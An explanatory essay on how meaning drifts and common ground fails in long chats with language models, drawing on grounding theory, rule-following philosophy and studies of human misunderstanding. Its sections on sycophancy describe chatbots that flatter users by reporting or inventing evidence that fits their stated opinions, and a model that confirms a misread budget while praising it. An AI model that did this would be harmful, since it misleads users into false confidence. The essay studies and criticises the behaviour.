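# Semantic drift and shared understanding in long conversations with language models

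## How people in a conversation come to share a meaning

Semantic drift is a change during a conversation in what one party takes a word, request or constraint to mean, without the other party's agreement. It can happen between any two people who talk for long enough. It matters for chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people plan, write and program with them over many turns and then act on the result. Most of the terms used to describe it come from philosophy and psychology and are decades older than chatbots.

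Suppose a user asks a model to help plan a party for 100 guests and adds, "keep the budget conservative". The user means that the party should cost little. The model interprets the phrase as a request for cautious estimates that leave room for surprises. For the venue, the food and the music in turn, the model proposes an option with a price, the user approves it, and the model confirms that the plan is still conservative. The items come to £6,000. The model then adds a 25% reserve of £1,500 and presents a total of £7,500, or £75 a guest. The user notices that something is wrong only after seeing this total.

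(What a model "takes" a word to mean requires no theory of machine minds. It is the reading that fits the model's replies and its arithmetic.)

Until the total appears, the user and the model have a hidden misunderstanding, meaning that they interpret something differently and neither has noticed. Their readings differed from the first turn, so this is not strictly drift. It would be drift if the model had first taken "conservative" to mean looking for cheap halls, as the user wanted, and then, after several turns about deposits and late cancellations, had taken it to mean padding the figures. The total would be the same in both cases, but a check at the first turn would catch only the original misreading.

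The phrase "semantic drift" has two other uses. Historical linguists apply it to words whose meaning changes across a whole community over generations, such as "meat", which once meant any kind of food. Some researchers on text generation apply it to a passage that starts out accurate but becomes false as the model keeps writing. Neither use describes the problem with the party, because no word has changed its meaning in English and every price in the £7,500 budget may be correct.

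### Common ground

The two planners lack what philosophers and psychologists call common ground, which is what the parties to a conversation take to be shared between them and believe the others also take to be shared. Ordinary conversation depends on it constantly. "She did it", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, makes little sense until the parties have settled who "she" is and what "it" was.

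Robert Stalnaker put common ground at the centre of the theory of conversation in the 1970s. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) starts from a simplified version in which common ground is common belief: everyone in the group believes a proposition, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. A speaker presupposes whatever they believe to be common belief. It follows that a proposition is common belief exactly when every member of the group believes that it is, and that when two people's presuppositions differ, at least one of them has a false belief. In the party example, both the user and the model are mistaken. The user presupposes that they have settled on low spending, the model proceeds as if they had settled on cautious estimates, and neither is common ground.

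No one could check an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. For two people, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts 30 propositions in the first four steps. In a more workable account, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, common ground rests on a shared basis, such as a spoken agreement to meet at noon. The conditions are that both people have the basis, that it indicates to each that the other has it, and that it indicates the same thing to both. In the party conversation, the basis is the sentence "keep the budget conservative", which the user typed and the model received. The first two conditions hold as well as they ever do, but the third fails because the sentence indicates one thing to the user and another to the model.

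It is debatable whether a language model can share common ground with a person at all. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that chatbots have no biography, profession or hometown, so people lack much of what they normally use to guess what a stranger knows. On its account, people treat the chatbot as a real but nonstandard partner and try to build common ground accordingly. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, doubt that mutual knowledge and belief are sensible aims between a person and a language model. It is enough for the model's later choices to fit what the user meant.

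### Presenting and accepting

Grounding means establishing common ground by giving and seeking evidence of understanding. The word has several other uses in computing. In the booklet for the ESSLLI summer-school workshop *Conversational Grounding in the Era of LLMs* (2024), Kristiina Jokinen distinguishes it from grounding a model in documents, which means supplying reliable texts for its answers. David Traum distinguishes it from symbol grounding, which ties language to non-linguistic concepts, and from visual grounding, which ties language to scenes. A model can quote the caterer's price list perfectly, and so be grounded in its documents, while the user and the model have no common ground about the budget.

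*Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) gives the standard account of how people establish shared meaning, drawing on transcripts of casual British conversation. Most earlier theories assumed that a sentence's content joins the common ground once a speaker utters it, unless someone signals trouble. Clark and Schaefer argued that people look for positive evidence of understanding. Their unit of conversation is the contribution, which takes two people to make. In the presentation phase, A offers an utterance, assuming that if B responds with evidence of a certain strength, A may conclude that B has understood. In the acceptance phase, B gives that evidence, expecting A to draw that conclusion.

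One of their transcripts resembles the party problem, in that one word has two readings. A speaker asks who "evaluates" a property, and the other answers that the building society's surveyor does. The first speaker replies that he meant "who decides what price it'll go on the market". He could tell from the answer that the other speaker had taken the wrong reading, and he corrected it in the next turn. This is a repair, a move that corrects a misunderstanding after someone has noticed it. The example also shows why a contribution is complete only in retrospect. If the questioner had accepted the answer about the surveyor, both would have gone on as if the question had been understood.

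A has to understand B's evidence too, so in principle the process could go on forever. Clark and Schaefer propose that each acceptance needs weaker evidence than the one before. For example, a caller reads out a library number, the other person repeats it, the caller says "yes", and the other person says thanks.

The parties stop short of perfect understanding, once they mutually believe that the partner has "understood what the contributor meant to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". That criterion varies with the purpose. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated back the number the operator gave them more than 70% of the time, which people rarely do with gossip. The two parties can also have different criteria, as when a father keeps testing a five-year-old who is sure that he has grasped the game. People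 also try to keep their joint effort down, which Clark and Brennan call the principle of least collaborative effort. On that principle, "Keep the budget conservative" is a sensible thing to type, because it is short, it usually works, and the partner can always ask what it means. It is probably clear enough for choosing napkins, but not for paying a deposit on a hall.

### How good is the evidence?

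Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence of understanding, roughly from weakest to strongest: continued attention, starting the relevant next contribution, an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a demonstration of what one has understood (a paraphrase, for instance), and a word-for-word repetition. David Traum, a computer scientist who has built dialogue systems on their model, finds little support for this order. *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration* argues that a demonstration is usually stronger evidence than a repetition, since repeating words proves only that one perceived them. Traum also warns that someone who makes a relevant next contribution may not have noticed what their partner said, if the contribution would have been just as relevant had the partner never spoken.

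Repetition ranks first for a phone number, because only the digits have to get across. It helps very little when a word has two possible meanings, which is the case the order below is meant for.

| Evidence, weakest first | In the party conversation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Silence, or simply carrying on | The user passes over a line about the reserve and asks about music | Whether the user read the line |
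| "OK", or repeating the words | "Understood, a conservative budget" | Which reading the speaker has in mind |
| A relevant next move | The model proposes a hall, with a price | Whether the hall was picked for its low price or for the certainty of its quote |
| A restatement in other words | "So you want to spend as little as you can" | Whether later choices will follow it |
| A correct action | The model cuts the costs and adds no reserve | Whether the next request will fare as well |

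This ranking places a relevant next turn lower, as evidence of understanding, than some would. Clark and Brennan call it "ordinarily an excellent piece of positive evidence", and they are right when a question has a narrow range of answers, which is how the surveyor case came to light. It is weaker evidence that a broad constraint has been understood, because many next turns would satisfy the constraint under either reading. Traum's complaint also applies to the revised ranking, which is based on reasoning about one kind of content and not on measurement.

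All of these moves, as well as clarifying questions and repairs, are grounding acts, which people use to establish common ground. A chat model can produce all of them in fluent English. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) warn that a model's acknowledgements can give a false sense of understanding. Poelitz and colleagues add that a model may merely repeat the user's expressions, without any shared plan behind them. They prefer to judge common ground by whether the model and user can act together successfully.

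### What a chat model works from

Written chat makes it harder to confirm understanding piece by piece. People face to face can nod, frown or interrupt. In the conversations that Clark and Schaefer studied, a new turn began after a median of 13 words, and during longer turns the listener acknowledged what was said after a median of nine, so misunderstandings had little time to grow. A chat model may set out a whole party plan in several hundred words, and one "looks good" from the user then has to serve as acceptance of everything in it, including the reserve. Unlike speech, chat leaves a record that both sides can consult, but the principle of least effort suggests that the user mostly won't scroll back.

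The model writes each reply from its context, which is all the text it receives at that moment, including the earlier turns and any standing developer instructions or stored user profile. It computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Unless the surrounding software keeps notes, there is no separate record that "conservative" means cheap. The model has to work out the meaning again each time from the text, which now includes ten turns about cancellations and deposits. When a conversation outgrows the space available, the software may drop early turns or replace them with a summary. If the summary changes the user's phrase to "wants a prudent budget", it keeps only one interpretation of that phrase, and the user may never see the summary.

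Training shapes how a model handles an ambiguous phrase. A model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing, and developers then tune it on human preferences. In the classic method, raters pick the better of two replies to the same context, and a second model learns to score each reply. If the scores are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first reply is 1/(1 + e^−(*s*₁ − *s*₂)). Developers then adjust the chat model so that its replies score higher, and they also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Shaikh and colleagues describe the outcome as systems trained primarily to follow instructions, which is only part of what a conversation requires. A rater can judge whether the first reply to the party request is clear and useful, but can't see the £7,500 that comes up ten turns later, so a confident guess may well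 score higher than a question about what "conservative" means.

### Understanding is not agreement

In this literature, "accept" can mean either that B has understood A or that B goes along with A. Clark and Brennan quote an exchange in which one speaker asks whether the other knew that mother had been drinking, and the other replies that she doesn't think mother had been drinking at all. The reply is strong evidence that she understood the question, but it rejects what the question took for granted. A listener can also go along with something he knows is false. Stalnaker imagines a man holding his baby daughter when a friend asks, "how old is he?" The father understands the question and knows the friend is wrong about the baby's sex, but he may simply give her age to keep the conversation moving.

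The two questions therefore need separate answers. The table applies them to the model's side of the party conversation.

| | The model agrees | The model does not agree |
|---|---|---|
| **The model has understood** | *Sound agreement:* it reads "conservative" as low spending and cuts the costs. *Sycophancy:* it reads the word correctly and still praises an expensive plan as frugal, because the user likes the plan. | *Open disagreement:* it reads the word correctly and replies that 100 guests cannot eat on that sum. |
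| **The model has not understood** | *Hidden misunderstanding:* it adds the reserve, and both approve each step. | *Cross purposes:* the user objects that £7,500 is not conservative, and the model replies that a 25% reserve is ample. |

Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or mirroring a user when the evidence does not warrant it. Its plainest form belongs in the top left cell with justified agreement, and only the facts about the budget distinguish the two. It can also occur in the cell below, since a model may flatter a user whose request it has misread. Everything in the left-hand column looks much the same to the user, because in each case the model says that the plan is nicely conservative. But the faults need different remedies. Asking the user what "conservative" means could resolve the hidden misunderstanding in one turn, but it would not help with a model whose replies already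 acknowledge that the user wants to spend little and which still calls £7,500 a bargain.

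## Why agreement is weak evidence of shared meaning

A user who hears "yes, understood" has some reason to think that the model has understood. The reason is weaker than it feels, and the argument for that takes three lines:

1. A finite exchange fits more than one interpretation of the words in it.
2. A partner who held any of several of those interpretations would say "yes" at the same points.
3. So the "yes" alone cannot show which of them the partner holds.

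The first premise is general, and philosophers have worked on it for decades. The second is about particular conversations and is sometimes false. If the user planning the party had typed "spend no more than £4,000", the first price list would have exposed most misreadings.

### Plus and quus

The best-known case for the first premise comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. She works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that she has her own past wrong, and that by "plus" she always meant "quus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives the rule:

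*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

On that rule she should have answered 5. Every sum she has ever done fits both rules, so her record cannot decide between them.

She may reply that she learned a general rule for adding, but the sceptic can give the words of that rule a deviant reading too. If she says that she is disposed to answer with the sum, the sceptic can raise the threshold to numbers too large for her to have any such disposition. The same problem arises outside arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) mentions "grue", which applies to things that are green before some date and blue afterwards. Until that date, a person's use of "green" is consistent with either meaning.

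The first premise above requires only the starting point of Kripke's sceptic, which is that a finite stretch of past use fits several rules. The sceptic goes on to conclude that there is no fact about what anyone means, even if we grant perfect memory and full knowledge of the person's mind and behaviour. Many philosophers reject that conclusion, and one can accept the starting point while believing that there are facts about meaning.

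Another reply, a practical one that Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, is that members of a speech community may say someone means plus by "plus" if her use agrees with theirs in enough cases. Schools everywhere teach plus rather than quus, and a single sum with larger numbers would expose anyone who had learned quus. Shared practice and later use usually narrow the possible meanings to one.

English speakers apply "conservative" to budgets in two senses, so common usage doesn't settle which one a speaker means, and neither reading requires a strange rule. In an ordinary conversation, the risk comes from having two or three reasonable readings like these. Later use of the word would reveal the difference, but the user may have already paid a deposit by then.

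### What a "yes" is worth

The second premise is a matter of degree, and Bayes' rule shows how much depends on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the user's and the model's readings match in 800 of 1,000 conversations and differ in the other 200. The model says "yes, understood" in 98% of the matches and 90% of the mismatches. If the user instead sets a check, the model passes it in 98% of the matches and only 10% of the mismatches.

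| Evidence | Seen in the 800 matches | Seen in the 200 mismatches | Chance of a match, given the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, understood" | 784 | 180 | 784 / 964 = 81% |
| A passed check | 784 | 20 | 784 / 804 = 97.5% |

The user began 80% sure that the readings matched. Hearing "yes" adds about one percentage point, while passing the check adds more than 17. A "yes" and a passed check are equally likely when the readings match, so the difference comes entirely from how likely each is when the readings differ. The "yes" multiplies the starting odds of 4 to 1 by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, while the passed check multiplies them by 0.98/0.10, or 9.8.

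A model that has misread a word and said "yes" once will probably say it again for the same reason, so repeated "yes" replies add almost nothing. Even if ten such replies were independent, they would raise the user's confidence only to about 90%, which is less than one check achieves. Hesitation is more informative. The readings differ in 20 of the 36 conversations where the model never says "yes".

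The conclusion depends on the 90% figure. If models said "yes" in only half of the mismatches, one "yes" would raise the user's confidence that the meaning is shared to 89%. A high figure is plausible for a broad request because the model bases both its plan and its confirmation on the same reading, so checking the plan against that reading reveals no error.

### What the parties can differ about

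Two readings can differ in what a phrase refers to, how broadly a concept applies, what a sentence presupposes, or what the user wants done. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) names the processes behind such differences. The table pairs each kind of difference with the closest process.

| What differs | Example | Nearest process in Abbaschian's taxonomy |
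|---|---|---|
| The referent | "Book the hall we liked", after talk of two halls | Referential misalignment: the parties attach one expression to different things |
| The extent of a concept | "Use local caterers", meaning the town to one party and the county to the other | Encoding ambiguity: the wording allows several readings and the listener picks the wrong one |
| A presupposition | "Cut the bar bill again", when nobody has cut it before | Presupposition mismatch: the sentence assumes something that the listener does not share |
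| The goal or a constraint | "Make it special", from a user who has not decided how | Intent underspecification: the speaker starts before settling what to ask for |

The two classifications match only loosely, because the four kinds sort misunderstandings by content and Abbaschian sorts them by where in the process they arise. He lists eleven processes at eight points. Eight mainly create a divergence, two mainly worsen an existing one, and the last, repair failure, determines whether anyone notices and corrects it.

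Abbaschian defines a misunderstanding as a divergence between the meaning a speaker sought to convey, *M*, and the meaning a listener reconstructs, *M̂*. The divergence counts when the distance *d*(*M*, *M̂*) reaches a threshold τ, at which the listener would act, commit or conclude differently from what the speaker wanted. It counts whether or not anyone notices. Abbaschian also distinguishes the size of a divergence from how easy it is to recover from. A small divergence with serious consequences can leave the conversation looking normal, while a big one may produce an obvious absurdity.

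Most of this is a proposal. Abbaschian calls the work a conceptual synthesis and leaves the distance function and the threshold unspecified, so nobody can yet use the formula to measure a conversation. The eight points are his own analysis of the literature. The last row of the table also fits the definition poorly, since a user who has not settled what she wants has no fixed *M* for the model to miss. The findings come from the experiments he reviews. In one, Corti and Gillespie (2016) had people converse with a conversational agent. Participants started repairs less often when they conversed through a text interface than when a person spoke the agent's words, and even less often when they knew that an agent had produced the words. If chat users behave the same way, a user's lack of complaint is also weak evidence of shared meaning.

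### A model of agreement that misleads

A model's "yes" is uninformative when the model would also say it after misreading the user. A sycophantic "yes" follows the user's opinion, so it misleads a user who takes it for independent evidence. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) model mathematically how sycophancy could make someone nearly certain of a falsehood, which they call delusional spiraling.

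The user in their model is unsure about a fact *H*. In their example, *H* = 1 means that vaccines are safe and *H* = 0 that they are dangerous, and in every simulation the truth is *H* = 1. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, drawn at random from her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws *k* pieces of evidence that bear on *H*.
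3. The bot reports one piece to her.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule and carries it into the next round.

With probability 1 − π, the bot picks a piece of evidence at random and reports it truthfully. With probability π, it flatters her by making whichever report, true or false, will most raise her confidence in the opinion she has just voiced. It does this for any opinion she voices, including a true one.

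After each report, she multiplies her odds on *H* = 0 by P(report | *H* = 0) / P(report | *H* = 1). In the basic version, she believes the bot is always impartial, so she treats each report as a random sample of the evidence. Chandra and colleagues set *k* = 2 and gave each piece of evidence a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth. A report for the falsehood therefore multiplies her odds on it by 1.5, and a report against it divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, she needs twelve more reports for the falsehood than against it to become 99% sure of it. They counted a spiral as catastrophic if she became 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds, and they ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1.

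| | User who believes the bot is impartial | User who knows it may flatter, but not how often |
|---|---|---|
| **Bot that may invent evidence** | Catastrophic spirals rise with π, to half of all conversations at π = 1 | Far fewer; still above the impartial bot's rate for π from 0.1 to 0.5, and declining from 0.6 |
| **Bot that reports only truths** | Fewer than with invention, but above the impartial bot's rate from π = 0.1 | Few; above the impartial bot's rate from π = 0.2 |

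Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial bot. To separate the effect of flattery from that of plain error, Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that invented evidence at random. It misled the trusting user too, but less often than the flattering bot at every level of π above zero, because its inventions did not follow her beliefs.

Even a bot that reports only truths can reinforce a user's false opinion by flattering her. Suppose the bot in the simulation flatters every time. It holds two true pieces of evidence, each with a 2/5 chance of pointing to the falsehood. If the user voices the false opinion, the bot reports support for it whenever at least one piece points that way, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If she voices the true opinion, she hears support for the falsehood only when both pieces point to it, or 16% of the time.

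At even odds these average 40%, the same rate as for an impartial bot, and she tends to move towards the truth. But once she is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, she voices it so often that most of the reports support it. Three misleading reports at the start are enough to take her past that point, and about 9% of conversations would start that way. After that, the average report moves her further from the truth, even though every report is true. She mistakenly treats the reports as a random sample, when the bot has selected them to please her.

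### How far to trust it

The large effect depends on the user having a wrong model of the bot. If she starts at even odds with an accurate model, probability theory implies that she can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of flattery she thought possible. Chandra and colleagues accept that the remaining increases can be small, but reply that even a tiny rate across a billion users affects a great many people. That is a fair point about public health, but the paper's title suggests a stronger result for well-informed reasoners than the simulations support.

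Some of the other assumptions are favourable to the user. She voices her opinions in proportion to how strongly she believes them, so she regularly gives the bot a chance to support the truth even when she leans the wrong way. If she always voiced the view she thought likelier, she would hear support for the falsehood from the truthful bot 64% of the time as soon as she leaned towards it at all. Another assumption is that the bot's sycophancy is fixed. According to *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), an extension by Gallacher lets it adapt to the user's satisfaction, which speeds up the spiral.

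The existing models' assumption that the chatbot is the only influence on the user works the other way. *Teacher Knows It Best* objects that a real user might ask a pharmacist, who would supply evidence that the bot had not selected. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, include the genuineness of sources and the user's liking for flattery, and derive two stable outcomes between which an opinion can switch. Chandra and colleagues' bot also has no memory, whereas *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) uses a statistical model in which a chatbot's earlier messages influence its later ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) draws on real conversations. Chandra and colleagues estimate that real bots flatter roughly 50% to 70% of the time, based on tests published in 2025, but those tests recorded sycophantic answers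 to medical and mathematical questions, which is a different quantity from π.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a related prediction on people. Their analysis implies that if a chatbot picks examples to fit the user's guess, Bayesian users will on average get no closer to the truth, while each grows more confident. They gave 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied further sequences. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 has a true example that fits the guess, the real rule, and "any increasing numbers". As in the quus problem, the example fits several rules and can't show which is right, but here they are rules that people actually consider.

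Of those who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used the chatbot with its default behaviour and 8.4% of those whose chatbot had instructions to confirm their guess. When the chatbot had instructions to contradict the guess, 14.1% found the rule, but the difference from 8.4% could be due to chance. In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to be enthusiastic and validating but none about which sequences to show, and 11.8% found the rule. The choice of examples may therefore have done more harm than the warm tone.

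The dropout rates call for some caution because 16.1% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The median participant also spent only 5.4 minutes on a number puzzle, which is very different from developing a delusion. Still, the experiment supports the central mechanism in real people, that examples chosen to fit a guess are a poor test of whether it is right.

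Neither the simulation nor the experiment concerns misunderstanding. In the model of Chandra and colleagues, *H* means the same to the user and the bot, and they understand each other's messages, but the user still ends up deluded. The result might extend to misunderstanding by analogy, though neither paper tests this. If *H* were "the model has understood my request" and each friendly restatement were a report selected to please, the same arithmetic would make a user increasingly sure of an understanding that did not exist.

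### Whether the model means anything

One might object to speaking of the model's "reading" because a language model means nothing by its words. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbot output is meaningful; output is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions; and chatbots have no such intentions.

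The second claim has a long history. Paul Grice held that to mean something is to intend to affect an audience by getting them to recognise that intention. David Kaplan thought the speaker's intention also settles which word they have used, so whether "racket" is the word for a noise or the word for sports equipment depends on which one the speaker intends. In support of the third claim, Stone and Stojnić point out that training rewards text for how well it suits the conversation, and nothing guarantees that the reward favours any particular message. They imagine a system that begins its answer with "Yes" whichever of two options it then endorses.

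Each claim has its opponents. Emily Bender and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", reject the first and treat the apparent meaning as the reader's illusion. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third and credit ChatGPT with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić reject the second. In their example, a doctor points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The doctor has Mary in mind, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch has stopped. The nurse medicates Jane at the wrong time and can rightly say that she followed the instruction, because the public meaning of the doctor's words differed from what he intended. On their view, a chatbot's words can likewise have their ordinary meaning without a mind behind them, through the words' history in human use and the way the system selects them.

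*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues that meaning belongs to the human side of the exchange. People interpret the output, decide whether it is correct and take responsibility for the consequences, while the model takes on no commitments. Greater ability would not change this, because Fenoglio's test is whether a system occupies a position in which others can challenge it and hold it to what it has said. No behaviour could pass that test, so experiments can't settle the matter, which he says is intentional. He leaves open whether future institutions might give an AI system such a position.

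The doctor's case does not refute him, because a hospital can hold a doctor accountable for a bad instruction but cannot hold a chatbot accountable. The chatbot's lack of accountability does not refute Stone and Stojnić either, because their claim is about sentences, not the system's standing. Much of the disagreement is over whether "meaning" should refer to what a sentence conveys by convention or to what a speaker is accountable for.

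A definition based on use avoids the quarrel. Two parties diverge over a term if their task could bring up a case to which one would apply the term and the other would not. They diverge over a request or constraint if the task could bring up an outcome that one would count as meeting it and the other would not. Stone and Stojnić can treat the model's use of a term as a fact about meaningful sentences, while Fenoglio can treat it as a pattern in text that people then assess. Restricting the cases to those within the task excludes quus and grue. To find a divergence, a check must find a discriminating case, on which the two readings give different answers. For "conservative", a cheap hall whose price may rise would be such a case.

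Semantic drift occurs when the set of cases to which one party would apply a term changes between an early turn and a later one, without both parties agreeing to the change. A model's replies vary from one run to the next, so its use of the term must be described as a rate. If the model calls the cheap hall "conservative" in 60 runs out of 100 and the user always would, they differ in 40.

Sycophancy complicates the comparison. A model that uses "conservative" for whatever the user likes will also agree with her about the cheap hall if she has shown her preference. Its answer is evidence of how it uses the word only if she asks before giving her own answer.

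## Undetected misunderstandings between people

People also misunderstand each other without noticing, so it is fairer to compare a chat model with people than with perfect understanding. Researchers need evidence from outside the conversation of what each person had in mind to count these misunderstandings, because the transcript may show only agreement.

### Two maps and one route

In the HCRC MapTask, a collection of 128 recorded conversations from 1991, maps provide evidence of undetected misunderstandings. One person, the giver, describes aloud a route drawn on their map. The other, the follower, tries to draw the same route on a second map. Neither can see the other's map, and the designers made the two differ on purpose. Some landmarks have different names on the two maps, some appear on only one, and some appear twice on the giver's map but once on the follower's.

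Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, examined 13,077 referring expressions from these conversations. A referring expression is a phrase that picks out a particular thing, such as "the parked van". Each one gets two labels, for the landmark that the speaker meant and for the landmark that the listener took it to mean. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, did the labelling from the transcripts and a list of the landmarks on both maps. It worked in four steps:

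1. Record which landmark the speaker meant.
2. Set aside phrases that only ask whether a landmark exists or deny that it does, as in "Do you have a parked van?"
3. For the rest, decide whether the listener reacted to the phrase, took it in without asking for a repeat, and linked it to a particular landmark.
4. If so, record which landmark that was, even if the listener had to imagine it because their own map lacks it.

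An expression counts as aligned if the two labels match, misunderstood if the listener linked it to a different landmark, and pending if the listener has not linked it to any landmark. In the first count, 7.07% of the expressions were classed as misunderstood, but most of these involved one landmark with two names. When a giver says "the old mill" and the follower's map has "mill wheel" at the same spot, they usually resolve the difference quickly. After Li and colleagues merged ten such pairs of names, 239 misunderstood expressions remained, or 1.82% of the total. Another 26% were pending, and excluding those raises the misunderstood rate to about 2.5%.

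| How the maps differ | Expressions | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark appears twice on the giver's map, once on the follower's | 956 | 12.0% |
| Landmark appears on one map only | 2,878 | 3.2% |
| Landmark has two names | 914 | 1.4% |
| No difference | 8,333 | 0.2% |

Duplicated landmarks account for 7% of the expressions but 48% of the misunderstandings. The follower's map shows only the copy farther from the route, and nothing on the map suggests that there is another. Where the maps matched, the few misunderstandings came mostly from similar names, such as "white mountain" and "slate mountain".

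In one conversation, the giver's map has two vast meadows and the follower's has only the upper one. The giver mentions "a meadow", meaning the lower one. The follower asks, "a vast meadow?", and the giver confirms, "a vast meadow". They now agree on the words but have different places in mind. Then the follower says the meadow is "just below the blacksmiths and carpenters", which is true only of the upper one, and the giver goes along with that. The misunderstanding has lasted only one turn, but neither has said there are two meadows. More than twenty turns later, the giver uses "a vast meadow" for the lower one again, and the follower can't locate it.

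The follower's description of where the meadow was served as a discriminating case, although nobody seems to have offered it as a check.

The 1.82% figure is approximate. One of the researchers checked GPT-5's labels for 504 expressions from three conversations and found at least one error in 5.6% of them, about three times the rate of misunderstanding. Many of those errors were about whether the listener had linked the expression to any landmark, rather than which one. But at the average rate, 504 expressions would include only about nine misunderstandings, too few to show how reliably GPT-5 detects them.

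GPT-5 missed one large case, in which the person giving directions mistook the end of the route for its start and the pair misunderstood each other for nearly half the conversation. Li and colleagues think GPT-5 overlooked this partly because it could see both maps and so treated the contradictions as noise. Their scheme also covers only landmarks, so two people who agree on every landmark but draw different paths between them count as aligned. Both problems would make the count too low. However, the designers made these maps to cause misunderstandings, so the 12% rate doesn't describe ordinary conversation.

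### Many concepts behind one word

Two speakers can compare where they think a meadow is on a map, but most words are harder to check. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested how much people's concepts differ, even for common nouns. They asked 1,799 people in the United States to judge one animal or politician each. Someone assigned "finch" answered 36 questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Each question came up twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not answering at random.

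A statistical method then grouped the people who had judged the same word. It balances using as few groups as possible against grouping only people who answer alike, and it allows for inconsistency in each person's answers. Each group stands for one version of the concept. With 100 people per word, the method found 5 to 13 versions for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. Depending on the word, the chance that two random people shared a version was roughly 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, gave similar numbers of versions. Most people agreed that seals are slippery, but they were split over whether seals are graceful.

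In the first experiment, people guessed for each of their answers how many out of 100 others would agree with them. They tended to guess about two thirds, whether the true figure was close to zero or close to 80%. Their guesses rose only where agreement was nearly universal.

These differences need not cause misunderstandings. Two people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin will still look at the same bird when one of them points it out. *Avoiding Conflict* discusses cases in which speakers can coordinate without conceptual agreement. A difference matters only if it could come up in the task. Few tasks depend on how similar finches are to whales, but people with different concepts of "graceful" could misunderstand a request for graceful decorations. The false belief that others agree is more troubling than the differences themselves, because someone who assumes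 that everyone shares their concept has no reason to ask what others mean.

Asking people for definitions might not reveal whether they mean the same thing. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, collected short personal definitions from 125 people and tested whether the definitions predicted which things the same people would count under each concept. The predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and a maximum of about 89% given how inconsistent people's own answers were. Some of the shortfall may come from the software that turned the definitions into numbers, but the result is a reason to ask about cases as well as definitions.

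Language models do not reproduce this human variety. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) had ten small open models each simulate many different people answering questions. Some of the questions were like those about the finch. None of the models came close to the diversity of real participants. Those models are now old, but if newer ones share the weakness, an experiment in which a model plays the user could miss misunderstandings that real users would cause.

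### The feeling of being understood

Speakers are poor judges of whether listeners have understood them. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), the psychologists Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly had people say ambiguous sentences aloud while trying to convey one meaning. According to Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, the study used 40 pairs of speakers and listeners. Each speaker read out twelve sentences with ambiguous grammar, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", and four with an ambiguous word, such as "letter". The speakers knew beforehand that the sentences were ambiguous.

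Listeners chose the wrong meaning 39% of the time, so they understood 61% of the sentences. The speakers thought that they had been understood 72% of the time, according to the Chicago Maroon, the university's student newspaper. Per 100 sentences, the results work out roughly as follows:

| | Speaker thought it got through | Speaker thought it failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Listener understood** | 54 | 7 |
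| **Listener misunderstood** | 18 | 21 |

Listeners misunderstood about a quarter of the sentences that speakers thought were understood (18 of 72). Schonwlad puts that share at 46%, which is inconsistent with the other figures. The figures are consistent only if 46% is the share of misunderstood sentences that speakers thought were understood (18 of 39).

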